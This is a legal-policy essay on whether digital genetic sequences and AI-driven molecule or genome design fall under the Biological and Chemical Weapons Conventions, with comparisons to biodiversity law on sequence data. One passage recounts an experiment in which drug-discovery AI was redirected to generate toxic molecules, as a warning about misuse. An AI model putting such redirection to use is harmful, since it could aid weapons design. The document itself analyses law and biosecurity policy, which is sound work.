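There is also the practical argument that a government with a virus's genetic sequence and the means to synthesise it doesn't need a stored sample. As Alexanian and colleagues recount, the United States warned the other parties in 2018 that controls on access to existing pathogens may be insufficient now that laboratories can synthesise viruses chemically.

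Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, goes further and suggests that a weapon may now be "a workflow of data and design tools" instead of a discrete object. But Giordano sees a shortcoming in the treaty, whose present language can be used to condemn a malicious product but does not address the work that leads to it, and proposes a new annex that the parties would update regularly. Someone who thinks the treaty already covers a sequence file can therefore cite Giordano's description of the danger, but not the legal conclusion.

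### Why the text points to matter

In ordinary English, an agent is something that acts. The 2006 understanding reflects this meaning when it refers to agents "whether they affect humans, animals or plants". The frozen virus only has to reach a suitable cell, which will then read its genome directly. A digital sequence differs because no cell can read a file, so somebody has to make a molecule first. Even then, the molecule may not work. *From prompts to genomes*, a paper on AI-driven sequence design, notes that a fluent sequence is not necessarily a feasible genome, since a virus also depends on packaging and on its host.

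The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" supports the broad reading less than it seems to. It makes how an agent was made irrelevant, which assumes that there is an agent. Building a virus by machine from a digital file doesn't exempt the virus from the convention, but it doesn't follow that the file was already a virus.

The word "quantities" is a more serious obstacle. The amount of a virus that a laboratory holds is evidence of its purpose, but a thousand copies of a file are no more useful to a weapons programme than one. A defender of the broad reading could answer that the word "types" is enough by itself, since some sequences may have no peaceful use however many copies exist. That may be right, but the quantity half of the test would still not apply to digital sequences.

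Other articles also fit the physical reading better. Article II requires states joining the treaty to destroy their prohibited items or divert them to peaceful purposes. In 2006 the parties stressed the need to protect "populations and the environment" while doing so, but deleting a file would endanger neither. Article X mentions information "for the use of" agents and toxins, which implies that the information is about agents. The United Kingdom similarly distinguished information from agents in 2011, when it proposed national oversight of "people, materials, knowledge and information" to prevent the use of agents and toxins as weapons.

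The text gives even less support for treating a digital sequence as a toxin. Hart and Trapp (2011), in *Science and Technology and their Impacts on the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, define toxins as toxic chemicals of natural origin, together with their structural analogues and derivatives. A string of letters recording a toxin's amino acids is not a chemical, so it falls outside this definition.

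The broad reading, which counts a digital sequence as a biological agent, would not outlaw public genome databases, because the general purpose criterion would protect them as it protects a hospital's cultures. The problem with the broad reading is that the Convention's wording doesn't describe a digital sequence, and an exception for peaceful purposes doesn't change that.

### What counts as a component

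The word "components" offers the most promising basis for bringing sequence data under Article I. The parties never defined it, so interpretation starts with its ordinary meaning, a part of a larger thing. The genome and the shell proteins are components of a virus, and a subunit is a component of a toxin. The order of the bases is a property of the genome. A file that records this order is not a component of the virus in the ordinary sense, just as an engineering drawing of a valve is not a component of the pump.

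DNA differs from a valve because its function is to carry information, and this is probably the best argument for reading "biological agent" broadly enough to include a digital sequence. But a genome performs that function by delivering the information to a cell in a form the cell can use, and the file lacks that form.

The wording around "components" also suggests that the term means physical things. The parties applied the same conditions to components as to agents, including the condition on types and quantities. The 1996 conference that introduced the term also listed genome studies as a relevant field of science, not as something covered. This is only limited support for a physical reading, because nobody at the time was debating whether digital files were covered.

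Even physical DNA can be difficult to classify. A gene that codes for a toxin is neither poisonous nor part of the toxin molecule, so it is awkward to call it a component of the toxin, though it may be a component of an engineered microbe that makes the toxin. British law avoids this problem because, under Schedule 5 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, as Alexanian and colleagues quote it, a reference to a toxin includes "any nucleic acid sequence coding for the toxin". The BWC's parties could agree on similar wording, but they haven't.

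### Where the argument about synthetic DNA stops

The chapter by Alexanian and colleagues comes closest to a full legal case for extending Article I towards sequences, although it covers synthetic DNA and RNA, not data. They describe gene synthesis as producing nucleic acid "from digital sequence data", so the data is the input and the nucleic acid is the product.

The chapter's main textual argument relies on the phrase "origin or method of production". That phrase is enough to show that a virus built from synthetic DNA is a biological agent, but not that the DNA itself is one. The chapter introduces "synthetic agents" as agents made from, or altered using, synthetic nucleic acids, and then concludes that the nucleic acids themselves are within the treaty's scope. That conclusion depends on the word "components", which the chapter quotes from a 2022 compilation of the parties' understandings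 but does not analyse. With that word included, the conclusion holds for DNA that makes up a substantial part of a dangerous virus, but it is weaker for a short stretch that the virus shares with harmless relatives.

The chapter is more cautious about what states must do. It says they may not transfer synthetic nucleic acid "destined to be used to make biological weapons", and it accepts that international law prohibits the specific use and not the material itself. Because few buyers will admit to a hostile purpose, companies that screen orders use the combination of what the customer wants and who the customer is as a proxy for intent. The sequence file shows which molecule the company would be making, and in legal terms it is evidence about a possible future agent.

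Alexanian and colleagues also draft an understanding for the next review conference that would call on governments to ensure that people who make or transfer synthetic nucleic acids screen the orders. They suggest placing it under Article IV, on prevention, and Article X, on peaceful exchange. They don't propose any change to the understandings on Article I, and screening doesn't require one, because a government can require a company to check a file without first deciding that the file is a weapon.

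Extending the argument to the file would require explaining how a description of a component can be a component, and what an excessive quantity of it would be. It would also require evidence that governments share the view, but the chapter's evidence is about synthesis. In 2012, for instance, a meeting of the BWC's parties agreed by consensus to support beneficial uses of gene synthesis while ensuring "their use is fully consistent" with the treaty's peaceful purpose. That agreement concerns how people should use a technology and does not change the status of the data.

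### What governments put on their control lists

National control lists show how governments describe the genetic material they regulate. In their review of export rules, Alexanian and colleagues found that every state they knew to have DNA synthesis companies controls the export of some nucleic acids. Most of these states control any "genetic element" that codes for certain genes of listed microbes or for listed toxins. China and South Africa instead control "genetic elements that contain nucleic acid sequences associated with the pathogenicity" of listed microorganisms. Under this second wording, the controlled element is a physical thing, distinct from the sequence it contains. Export lists cover technical information under separate headings.

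Domestic rules are patchier. The relevant lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea cover whole pathogens and don't explicitly mention synthetic nucleic acids. The US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the country regulates most closely, does include them if they "can produce infectious forms" of a listed virus or encode the toxic form of a listed toxin. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has read the part about viruses narrowly, to cover only nucleic acids that are "inherently infectious and are immediate precursors to virus production" without help from outside factors, which rules out a digital file.

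The word "sequence" is ambiguous because biologists use it both for a stretch of DNA and for the letters that describe it. Negotiators in biodiversity law have argued over much the same ambiguity. The context usually shows which one a regulation means. Britain's Schedule 5, for example, lists "dangerous substances", and one of its clauses covers a sequence that makes an organism more harmful "when inserted into any other living organism". That clause refers to the DNA itself, since a text file can't be inserted into an organism.

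These rules are only modest evidence of what Article I means. Governments control many things that the treaty doesn't ban, so listing an item shows that they think it needs watching, not that they think it is a weapon. If governments generally believed that pathogen DNA was itself an agent, more of them would probably regulate it domestically. Alexanian and colleagues call the difference between export and domestic lists "unjustified". That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the difference also weakens their claim that state practice supports their position. They report no comparable practice for sequence data alone.

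### One genome at four stages

Take an imaginary virus that causes severe disease in people and whose genome scientists published years ago.

A genome in a public database is a record that anyone can read, and vaccine designers and diagnostic companies use such records every day. The record isn't an agent or a component, and even if it were, its peaceful uses would justify it. A weapons programme that downloads it holds the same data as everyone else. The programme itself may break the treaty, but whether keeping the file is part of developing a weapon depends on what the verbs in Article I cover.

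When a customer sends the sequence to a synthesis company, the order contains the same sequence data as the database entry, but it also names a person who wants the molecule. This can change the legal position of several people without changing the status of the file. The company has to examine the sequence to find out whether it needs an export licence. The government of the country where the company operates has a duty to prevent the making of biological weapons, and the order is its last chance to act before the molecule is made.

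When the company makes the DNA in fragments, there is physical material that could count as a component. Quantity also becomes relevant, because an inspector could ask how much of the DNA the customer has and why. The parties have not agreed how large or distinctive a fragment must be to count as one, and national rules differ. The US rule would apply only if the fragment were infectious on its own. A French order of 2023 covers fragments of listed viruses above 800 base pairs, while the British schedule covers nucleic acid "contiguous or fragmented" if it can encode an infectious form of a listed microbe. Under Article I, it is sensible to ask whether the fragments together make up a substantial part of the virus, and then whether the customer has a peaceful reason to hold them.

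There is little doubt that a complete construct capable of producing infectious virus counts as a biological agent, because the parties have agreed that the convention covers artificially created agents. The only remaining question is whether possessing it is justified, as it would be for a sample from a patient.

The legal status therefore changes between the order and the fragments, when the company makes the first molecule. The drafters of the CWC wanted to cover materials one step before the weapon and did so by naming precursors, but the BWC has no equivalent category. The line may look arbitrary when a company can fill an order in days. That speed gives governments a good reason to check orders, but not to treat a sequence as if it were the virus.

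### A genome with no natural original

The virus in the hypothetical case exists in nature, so its file describes something already known to be dangerous. An AI model can also propose a genome that nobody has found in nature. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete genomes of this kind that worked. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026.

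The researchers tested whether genome language models, which learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text, could design a whole functioning genome. They chose bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, partly because these might treat infections that resist other drugs. Their template was ΦX174, a small, well-studied phage with 11 genes that infects *E. coli*. Two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, generated thousands of candidates, from which the team selected 302. They synthesised and assembled 285 of these, and 16 produced viable phages. In tests on eight strains of *E. coli*, the phages inhibited only the intended strain and, in 15 cases, one other.

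People disagree about how new these phages are. Their genomes were between 93.2 and 98.8 per cent similar to their nearest natural relatives, and some definitions treat anything below 95 per cent as a new species. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) answers "not really", because the team had given the models extra training on close relatives of the template. Eukaryote compares the models to a chatbot that studies many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* and then produces a poem about an albatross. King and colleagues can reply that 13 of the 16 genomes contain mutations they could not reproduce from any known natural sequence. Both descriptions seem right, since the phages are variations on a known virus but not copies of it.

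The dispute hardly matters for Article I, because the 2006 understanding covers agents that someone has "artificially created or altered", which includes both truly new viruses and variations on existing ones. The phages raise no concern under the treaty, because research on treating infections is a peaceful purpose. A virus designed in the same way to harm people would be a biological agent as soon as it existed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, found no published study that had taken a novel human pathogen from AI design to experimental validation.

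A *file* with no natural original is a weaker candidate for an agent than the sequence of a known virus, which at least describes something that works. King and colleagues screened their designs by computer, yet 269 of the 285 genomes they built yielded no viable phage. If each file had been an agent, most would have been agents incapable of infecting anything, and nobody could have identified the others without making the DNA. Some designs are never built. McCarty points out in *AI-Designed Phages* that the developers of Evo 2 had earlier used it to design a yeast chromosome and small bacterial genomes that remained "entirely confined to a computer".

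Only nine of the 16 working phages had exactly the genome that the model had written. The other seven had picked up changes during synthesis or the first round of growth, and some of those changes were essential for the phage to survive. In those cases, the genome in the original file would not have produced a working virus, and the working genome was not on file until somebody sequenced the phage.

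New genomes are harder to cover with control lists than with the treaty. A rule that covers genes "specific to any listed virus" may miss a design that resembles nothing on the list, whereas Article I does not rely on a list. Alexanian and colleagues therefore want governments to work towards lists based on what a sequence does instead of which organism it comes from. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that when the phage study appeared in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies to screen synthesis orders for dangerous sequences. Most governments still leave this screening to the companies' discretion.

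## Does biodiversity law's treatment of digital sequences help?

Governments have argued for years under another treaty, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), about whether sequence data is the same thing as the biological material it describes. The CBD gives countries a claim to share in the benefits when others use their plants, animals and microbes. When companies began working from published sequences instead of samples, the parties had to decide whether that claim extended to data. Their dispute is the nearest precedent for asking whether a file can be a biological agent under the Biological Weapons Convention.

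### Material or information

Article 2 of the CBD defines "genetic material" as "any material of plant, animal, microbial or other origin containing functional units of heredity", which roughly means genes. It defines "genetic resources" as genetic material "of actual or potential value". Under Article 15, a country can require foreign users to get its consent and agree on terms before they take samples of its genetic resources. In return, users share the research results and the profits.

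Provider countries, including Brazil, India and the African states, feared that sequence data would let companies avoid this bargain. *CBD COP17* (John and Chandrashekar, 2026) explains that a company can download a genetic code and develop a medicine or a crop variety from it without handling the organism. It cites an analysis in which Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, complains that the big databases let users download sequences anonymously. If a country cannot tell who used its data, it does not know whom to ask for a share of the benefits.

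These countries made two legal arguments. The first was that the data is a genetic resource, because genetic material is valuable for the information it carries. Brazil adopted this view in its 2015 biodiversity law, which defines the country's genetic heritage as information of genetic origin. The second was that somebody must have sequenced a sample to obtain the data, so profits from the data are benefits from using the sample. This argument works even if the data is not itself a genetic resource.

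User countries, including Japan, Switzerland and the members of the European Union, relied on the word "material", arguing that a database entry describes functional units of heredity but doesn't contain any. They added that a provider worried about data could restrict how the data were used by contract when granting access to the sample, and that requiring consent for every sequence would severely hinder research that compares thousands of them.

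The treaty's text favors the user countries on whether data is a resource. Their position on benefits is weaker, because Article 15 expressly covers the results of research, and a sequence is such a result. Sharing those benefits is difficult in practice, though, because one product may draw on sequences from dozens of countries, and database records often don't show where the original sample came from.

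### A fund without a definition

In Montreal in December 2022, the CBD's parties agreed that users should share the benefits from "digital sequence information on genetic resources". They set up a separate multilateral mechanism so that users would pay into a common fund instead of negotiating with each country of origin. They did not say whether the data was a genetic resource, nor did they define "digital sequence information". In 2018 they had called it a placeholder until they agreed on a better term, and their experts had disagreed over whether it should cover only DNA and RNA or also proteins and other molecules.

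The working rules came two years later in Cali, Colombia, in a decision published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The decision created the Cali Fund and set out who should pay:

- A company is large enough if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.
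- If it also benefits directly or indirectly from sequence data, it should contribute 1 per cent of its profits or 0.1 per cent of its revenue, "as an indicative rate".
- Public databases, universities and public research institutes are not expected to pay.
- A company that pays receives a certificate, which frees it from any further expectation to share money under the mechanism for that year.

The word "should" is important. The parties "invited" governments to create incentives for companies to contribute, but did not require them to. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on environmental talks, also noted that parts of the decision are non-binding.

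The parties deliberately left the old argument unresolved. They recorded that the mechanism is "without prejudice" to national rules on access and benefit-sharing and does not affect anyone's rights or obligations under existing agreements, so Brazil can keep its law and Japan its reading of "material". Some of the wording favours the user countries. For example, the phrase "the genetic resources from which the digital sequence information is derived" treats the resource and the data as two things. But the reservations would make it hard to present that phrase as an agreed interpretation of the CBD. The parties to the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which contains the CBD's detailed rules on access, were equally cautious in February 2025. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2025), they only took note of the Cali decision.

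The fund opened in February 2025, and its designers had mentioned a possible $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). At the indicative rate, one qualifying company with a profit of $5 million would pay about seven times that total. A policy adviser told AFP that no country had passed or was discussing legislation to encourage contributions. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation objected that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how companies use data in drug discovery.

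The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A letter from the COP17 Presidency, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, listed the outstanding issues for a consultation with ministers in the last week. These included how companies should calculate their payments, when the fund should issue certificates and how it should distribute the money, but not how to define the data.

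The president then submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. Under the draft, the parties would reaffirm the indicative rates, although they had planned in Cali to set actual rates at this conference. They would also collect views on what "direct and indirect use" of the data means, and create a new working group to develop the mechanism further and report to the next conference, in 2028. Countries approved all the major negotiating texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), but there is no sign that they tried to settle whether data is a genetic resource.

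In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), a network of civil society groups warned that the mechanism must not become a new route for "extracting, digitising and commercialising" the Global South's genetic resources without prior consent. A fund that collects money after the data has been used doesn't meet the demand for prior consent.

### AI companies as users of the data

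The Cali decision includes AI in an indicative list of sectors that may benefit from sequence data, alongside pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding. A company that trains a biological design tool on public genomes therefore seems to be a user that should contribute if it is large enough. Three companies had paid by October 2026, including TierraViva AI, a British firm in this business, which gave $1,000.

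The decision does not treat a trained model as sequence data or as a genetic resource. One paragraph says that organisations running "databases tools and models" that depend on sequence data should tell their users that profits may have to be shared, and should require information on where samples came from. It is unclear whether "models" here includes AI models, and the paragraph applies only to organisations that also make the sequence data publicly available. A developer that publishes a model's weights does not clearly do that, because the weights are not a copy of the genomes in the training set, though a model may be able to reproduce parts of them.

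The unsettled phrase "direct and indirect use" matters a great deal for AI. A drug company might design an enzyme with a model that another firm trained on millions of natural proteins. Even if the drug company never opened a sequence database, its product would not exist without one. The question to ministers about calculating payments also matters for AI. If companies must pay on their total revenue, the developer of a general-purpose model whose training data included some genomes could face a large bill for a tiny part of its business.

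The negotiators were therefore asking who profits from a model and how much those who profit should pay, so they did not need to decide what kind of thing a model is.

### The high seas treaty names the data

States took a more direct approach in the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the high seas treaty. They adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026. Its definition of "marine genetic resources" closely follows the CBD's wording, including "any material" and "functional units of heredity". But its rules on sharing benefits apply both to marine genetic resources and to "digital sequence information on marine genetic resources".

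The negotiators named digital sequence information separately rather than relying on the definition of marine genetic resources to cover it. If that definition already included sequences, the separate mention would add nothing, and interpreters try to avoid readings that make words redundant. But the negotiators left digital sequence information undefined, as the CBD's parties had. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization's members adopted in May 2025, also names pathogen materials and sequence information side by side. This matters here because the agreement's subject, dangerous pathogens, overlaps with that of the BWC.

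### What carries over to the BWC

If states add express words when they want a treaty to cover data, the lack of such words in Article I of the BWC suggests that it does not cover data. This supports reading "agent" and "components" as physical things, but only modestly, for three reasons.

Negotiators often add words to prevent an argument, even when they think the existing words are enough. By 2023 they had watched the CBD's parties quarrel over data for years and had good reason to be explicit. The BWC's drafters faced no such quarrel in 1971. A clarification also need not imply an earlier gap. When the BWC's parties declared in 1986 that the treaty covers artificially created agents, nobody took this to mean that such agents had been lawful until then.

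The texts also differ in that the CBD's definition relies on the word "material", which doesn't appear in Article I of the BWC. A supporter of the broad reading can fairly say that "biological agents" is a more open term. The word "quantities" in Article I suggests physical things, but less directly than "material" would.

Finally, neither the CBD nor the high seas treaty is an agreement about the BWC. Their parties overlap heavily with the BWC's, but those states were not applying the BWC when they negotiated about enzymes and seed varieties. Under the Vienna Convention's rules, what they said there is therefore not subsequent practice under the BWC. It is useful evidence of how states usually draft treaties, but it can't decide the meaning of Article I.

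Another objection to the analogy is that the two treaties attach different consequences to what they cover. Classifying data as a genetic resource under the CBD gives a country rights over it and perhaps an income, while classifying it as an agent under the BWC would make it unlawful to hold without a peaceful justification. Many developing countries wanted a broad reading of the CBD because they expected to gain from it, but a broad reading of the BWC could restrict their access to technology. A government can consistently hold that a virus's sequence is a genetic resource and not a biological agent. The high seas treaty also exempts military activities, where the BWC matters most, from its rules on genetic resources.

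The case for treating data like matter was stronger in the CBD than it is in the BWC. The CBD is concerned with the value that people get from genetic resources, and a company can get much of that value from the sequence alone. The BWC is concerned with disease, which a sequence cannot cause until someone makes the molecule. Even so, the CBD's parties never agreed to treat data like matter, which counts somewhat against the broad reading of the BWC. The evidence is limited because the resistance in the CBD had as much to do with money and open science as with the meaning of "material".

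The CBD is more useful as a model for drafting. Its parties found a way to regulate sequence data while disagreeing about what it was, and the BWC's parties could do the same. For example, they could agree that governments should oversee databases of the most dangerous sequences, "without prejudice" to the scope of Article I. Under a comparable provision of the Cali decision, parties that fund or host sequence databases should ensure that the operators carry out the decision.

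The Cali Fund is nearly empty, but the analysts AFP interviewed blamed voluntary payments, weak incentives, and companies' doubts about how the fund would spend their money. None of them blamed the missing definition, so the shortfall doesn't show that such compromises fail. A BWC understanding of this kind would have a firmer basis than voluntary payments, because measures on data would be a way to meet the binding duty in Article IV.

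A government could not tell from such a compromise whether its own files are lawful. A vague boundary is tolerable in a levy, where the worst result is that some company pays too much or too little. In a weapons ban, it could let one state accuse another of a grave violation over a file that the other sincerely believes is outside the treaty. If the parties left the file's status open, they would have to judge such an accusation by what the accused state was doing with the file.

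## When does designing a weapon on a computer count as developing it?

Both conventions forbid states to "develop" the weapons they cover. Neither defines the word or mentions research in its ban. The ban on development matters more than the other bans for work on a computer, because a state can develop a weapon that does not exist yet.

### The lost clause on research

The BWC nearly contained a ban on research. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in a working paper. It wanted to ban research aimed at prohibited production. It also wanted civil health authorities to have access to any research that might arouse suspicion, and such work to be open to international investigation if required. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reprints the paper in its history of the negotiations.

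On 10 July 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley presented a full draft treaty in Geneva. The draft, reproduced in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), kept the ban on research but not the rules on access. Parties would have undertaken not to produce or acquire the weapons and, in a separate paragraph, not to conduct, assist or permit "research aimed at production" of them. Neither undertaking used the verb "develop".

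Britain's revised draft of 1970 kept the research clause, but the final treaty was based on a different text. The Soviet Union and its allies submitted their own draft on 30 March 1971, and its title in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention Submitted to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) already referred to "Development, Production, and Stockpiling". Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* recounts that the United States and the Soviet group introduced identical drafts that August. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in December, with an Article I that banned development but left out research.

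This history can be read to mean that the negotiators left out a proposed ban on research because they wanted research to stay free, or that "develop" covers much of what the British clause would have banned. Joseph Godber, a British minister, gave the second reading some support in November 1971, when he told Parliament that the treaty covered "much the same ground" as the 1969 draft. According to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record, the main difference he named was not the research clause.

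That is thin evidence, because "development" was already a stock word in disarmament talks. According to SIPRI's history, the General Assembly used it in 1966 and the UN Secretary-General in 1969, so the drafters could have adopted it without thinking about the British clause. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, suggests that they may have left research out because civilian and military research are so hard to tell apart. If so, the omission does not show that the negotiators approved of research on weapons. Still, the treaty does not ban research as such, so anyone who accuses a state over a research project has to show that the project was development.

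### Where research ends

Commentators on the BWC mostly agree that there is no sharp line between research and development. Goldblat writes that the treaty does not restrict biological research, but that a country can develop warfare agents in research facilities. Calling a facility a research laboratory therefore does not determine whether its work counts as development.

The University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024), a set of teaching slides, quotes a proposal by Nicholas Sims, a British scholar of the treaty. Sims suggested that the Fifth Review Conference return to the British wording, and perhaps also declare that research and development are so "intrinsically related" that the ban on one requires a limit on the other. Sims admitted that this would not show when a line of research crosses the threshold, but thought it would shift the burden of proof to the researcher.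 The parties have not adopted the idea. The proposal suggests that Sims did not think the existing text clearly covered research.

Sims nevertheless read the ban on development broadly. In a later article, quoted by Poli (2022) in *Chemical and Biological Weapons’ Disarmament*, Sims argues that the BWC bans "preparatory steps toward weaponization" as well as weaponization itself. Designing an agent for a weapon would be such a step in the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

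In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention declared that experiments releasing harmful pathogens or toxins into the open air are inconsistent with Article I if they have no peaceful justification. Work can therefore breach Article I even if it is only an experiment. But these experiments use real pathogens or toxins, so the declaration gives little guidance on a project that uses neither.

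Governments have also accused one another of running programmes at an early stage. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the US official John Bolton said in November 2001 that Libya and Syria had offensive programmes "in the research and development stage". Bolton added that they might be able to produce small amounts of agent, so his accusation went beyond paper designs. Syria had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

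The CWC's text gives more guidance than the BWC's on what "develop" means. Article XI protects the parties' right "to conduct research with, to develop, produce" and use chemicals for permitted purposes, which treats research and development as different activities. Article III requires each party to declare any facility used since 1946 primarily to develop chemical weapons, including "laboratories and test and evaluation sites". Development under the CWC can therefore happen in a laboratory, before production begins.

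The CWC permits research, but the clause that does so ends with "or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in full in Bertha, 2023, *Interconnectivity of CBW Regimes in Light of Advances of Science and Technology*). The word "other" implies that the research must be peaceful too, so a weapons programme is not exempt just because its work is described as research.

### The case for including design

On the broad reading, designing an agent for a hostile purpose is the first stage of developing it, even without a physical sample. This fits the way people ordinarily use "develop". Engineers are developing an aircraft while it is still a set of drawings, and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was already in development in January 2020, when scientists finalized its genetic sequence on a computer.

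The structure of Article I of the BWC also supports counting design work as development. The same verb governs both of its paragraphs, so a state may not develop agents or the equipment for delivering them. A government that drew up detailed plans for a spray tank to spread disease would be developing that tank before anyone built it. It would be odd if "develop" included design work for equipment but not for agents.

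The treaty's purpose supports the same conclusion. By the time a weapon exists, the bans on producing and retaining it already apply, so a ban on development is useful mainly because it applies earlier. It would lose much of its value if a state could do everything except the last few weeks of laboratory work without breaching it.

### The case for requiring something physical

On the narrow reading, a state develops a weapon only when it takes some step towards making an actual agent or device. Article I forbids parties to develop agents and toxins, and information about an agent is not itself an agent. A team with only a file may have learned how an agent might be made without having begun to make one.

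Supporters of this reading can also explain what the word "develop" adds to the treaty even if the word doesn't cover design on a computer. A laboratory may lawfully hold a small sample of a pathogen for vaccine work. If it then alters the sample to make a better weapon, it is developing a banned agent, even though it may have produced very little and acquired nothing new.

Other treaties show that drafters can name the earlier stage when they want to include it. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check the legality of new weapons during their "study, development, acquisition or adoption". "Study" comes before "development", and the BWC has no equivalent word. The comparison is only moderately helpful, since the protocol came later and deals with a different problem. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence,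 Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that a review under Article 36 of a weapon that picks its own targets would probably have to include its software.

The narrow reading also gives researchers more protection from false accusations. Researchers routinely model how toxins act and how viruses might change. If design can be a violation, a hostile government could accuse a vaccine laboratory based on its files. Legally, the broad reading applies only to work with a hostile purpose, so honest researchers would break no rule. But they could still be accused, because hostile and peaceful work look most alike at the design stage.

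### Which reading fits better

Comparing the BWC's language versions helps a little. The French text uses *mettre au point*, which suggests getting something into working order and so tends to support the narrow reading. The Russian text uses *razrabatyvat'*, an ordinary word for working something out or designing it, which tends to support the broad reading. In all three languages, including English, the word could mean directed work to create a particular weapon. Under that meaning, design counts as development if it is meant to lead to a weapon, but open-ended study of what makes a molecule toxic does not.

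This is closer to the broad reading, and it seems the better view of both treaties. The design must be connected to a weapon that somebody intends to have, but no sample need exist. A programme that generates candidates, selects one and refines it for production has begun to develop a weapon, whereas a scientist who asks whether such a molecule is possible, with no plan for anyone to make it, has not.

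This view relies heavily on purpose at the design stage, when purpose is hardest to establish. The narrow reading avoids that difficulty, but under it a state could finish designing an entire arsenal without breaking the law. That was less of a problem in 1972, when turning a plan into an agent usually took long laboratory work. The narrow reading leaves out a larger share of weapons development as the work remaining after design shrinks.

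### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

An experiment published in 2022 by scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses machine learning to look for new drugs, shows how much depends on purpose. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect the two conventions. The organisers wanted to know how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists said they had never considered this before.

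To prepare for the talk, the scientists set their software, which normally steers away from toxic molecules, to look for them. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the software generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the chosen threshold in less than six hours. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic. The scientists made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction.

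The team was not developing a chemical weapon under either reading. Its work falls outside the narrow reading because it had only data, and outside the broad one because it wanted to warn people about misuse and had no plan to make or use the molecules.

Suppose an army's weapons department had ordered the same run and asked for a shortlist to synthesise. The output could be identical. On the narrow reading, the army has still not developed anything, but on the broad reading it has started to, or will have by the time its chemists choose which molecules to pursue. A raw list of 40,000 candidates is a long way from a weapon, so it is reasonable to wait for that choice before calling the work development, unless the programme was clearly going to make whatever it found.

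The number 40,000 can be misleading because it counts different molecules, none of which was made. The length of such a list may reflect only how long the computer ran.

A ban on generating such lists regardless of purpose would also apply to people working to uphold the treaty. In its 2026 report on AI, the OPCW working group said the organisation could use similar modelling to anticipate dangerous new chemicals that the treaty's schedules do not list.

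### Whose purpose counts

Under both treaties, the state's purpose matters most, because the state is the party that took on the obligations. The state acts through its ministries, armed forces and government laboratories, and under the general law of state responsibility it is also responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions.

One experiment can serve both a scientist's curiosity and a defence ministry's needs, and the scientist may not see it as weapons research. In 1968 the biochemist Ernst Chain defended British university researchers who took money from the government's microbiological laboratory at Porton. He argued that their studies were fundamental science with little or no relation to biological warfare, and that scientists are not responsible for how their results are used. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, answered that the studies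 were both sound basic science and weapons research. He pointed to US Defense Department rules under which the department paid for research abroad only if it was "clearly significant" in meeting urgent defence needs.

Leitenberg concluded that the government's intention is "the determining factor", which is the right approach for a treaty between governments. If an army hires a company to design toxins for a weapon and tells the staff that they are working on an antidote, the staff's innocence does not excuse the state. If a government scientist secretly designs a toxin to commit a private murder, that does not show that the state has a weapons programme, though it may show that the state failed in its separate duty to prevent such acts.

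The company that wrote the design software usually has a different purpose from the person using it. A weapons programme that uses a drug firm's software cannot rely on the firm's peaceful aim to make that use lawful, but the programme's hostile aim does not turn the firm's earlier work into weapons development. Whether supplying the software counts as assistance is a separate question.

Under the treaties, a model has no purpose of its own. An automated search for painkillers that unexpectedly turns up a dangerous molecule therefore doesn't count as developing a weapon. If people then select that molecule and start improving it for use in shells, they have begun to develop one.

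### Proving purpose from a file

A file has no quantity to measure, so an investigator can judge it only by the type of agent it describes and the circumstances in which someone made it.

The BWC's wording can make the accuser's task even harder. Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, points out that Article I bans only agents with "no justification", so a state can offer any peaceful justification, however minor, and claim to be within the law. Raxter looks to later state practice and evolving interpretation to narrow this gap. The existing text already narrows it partly, because the justification has to fit the type of agent. A government that says it designed a toxin for vaccine research should be able to identify a vaccine project that needed it.

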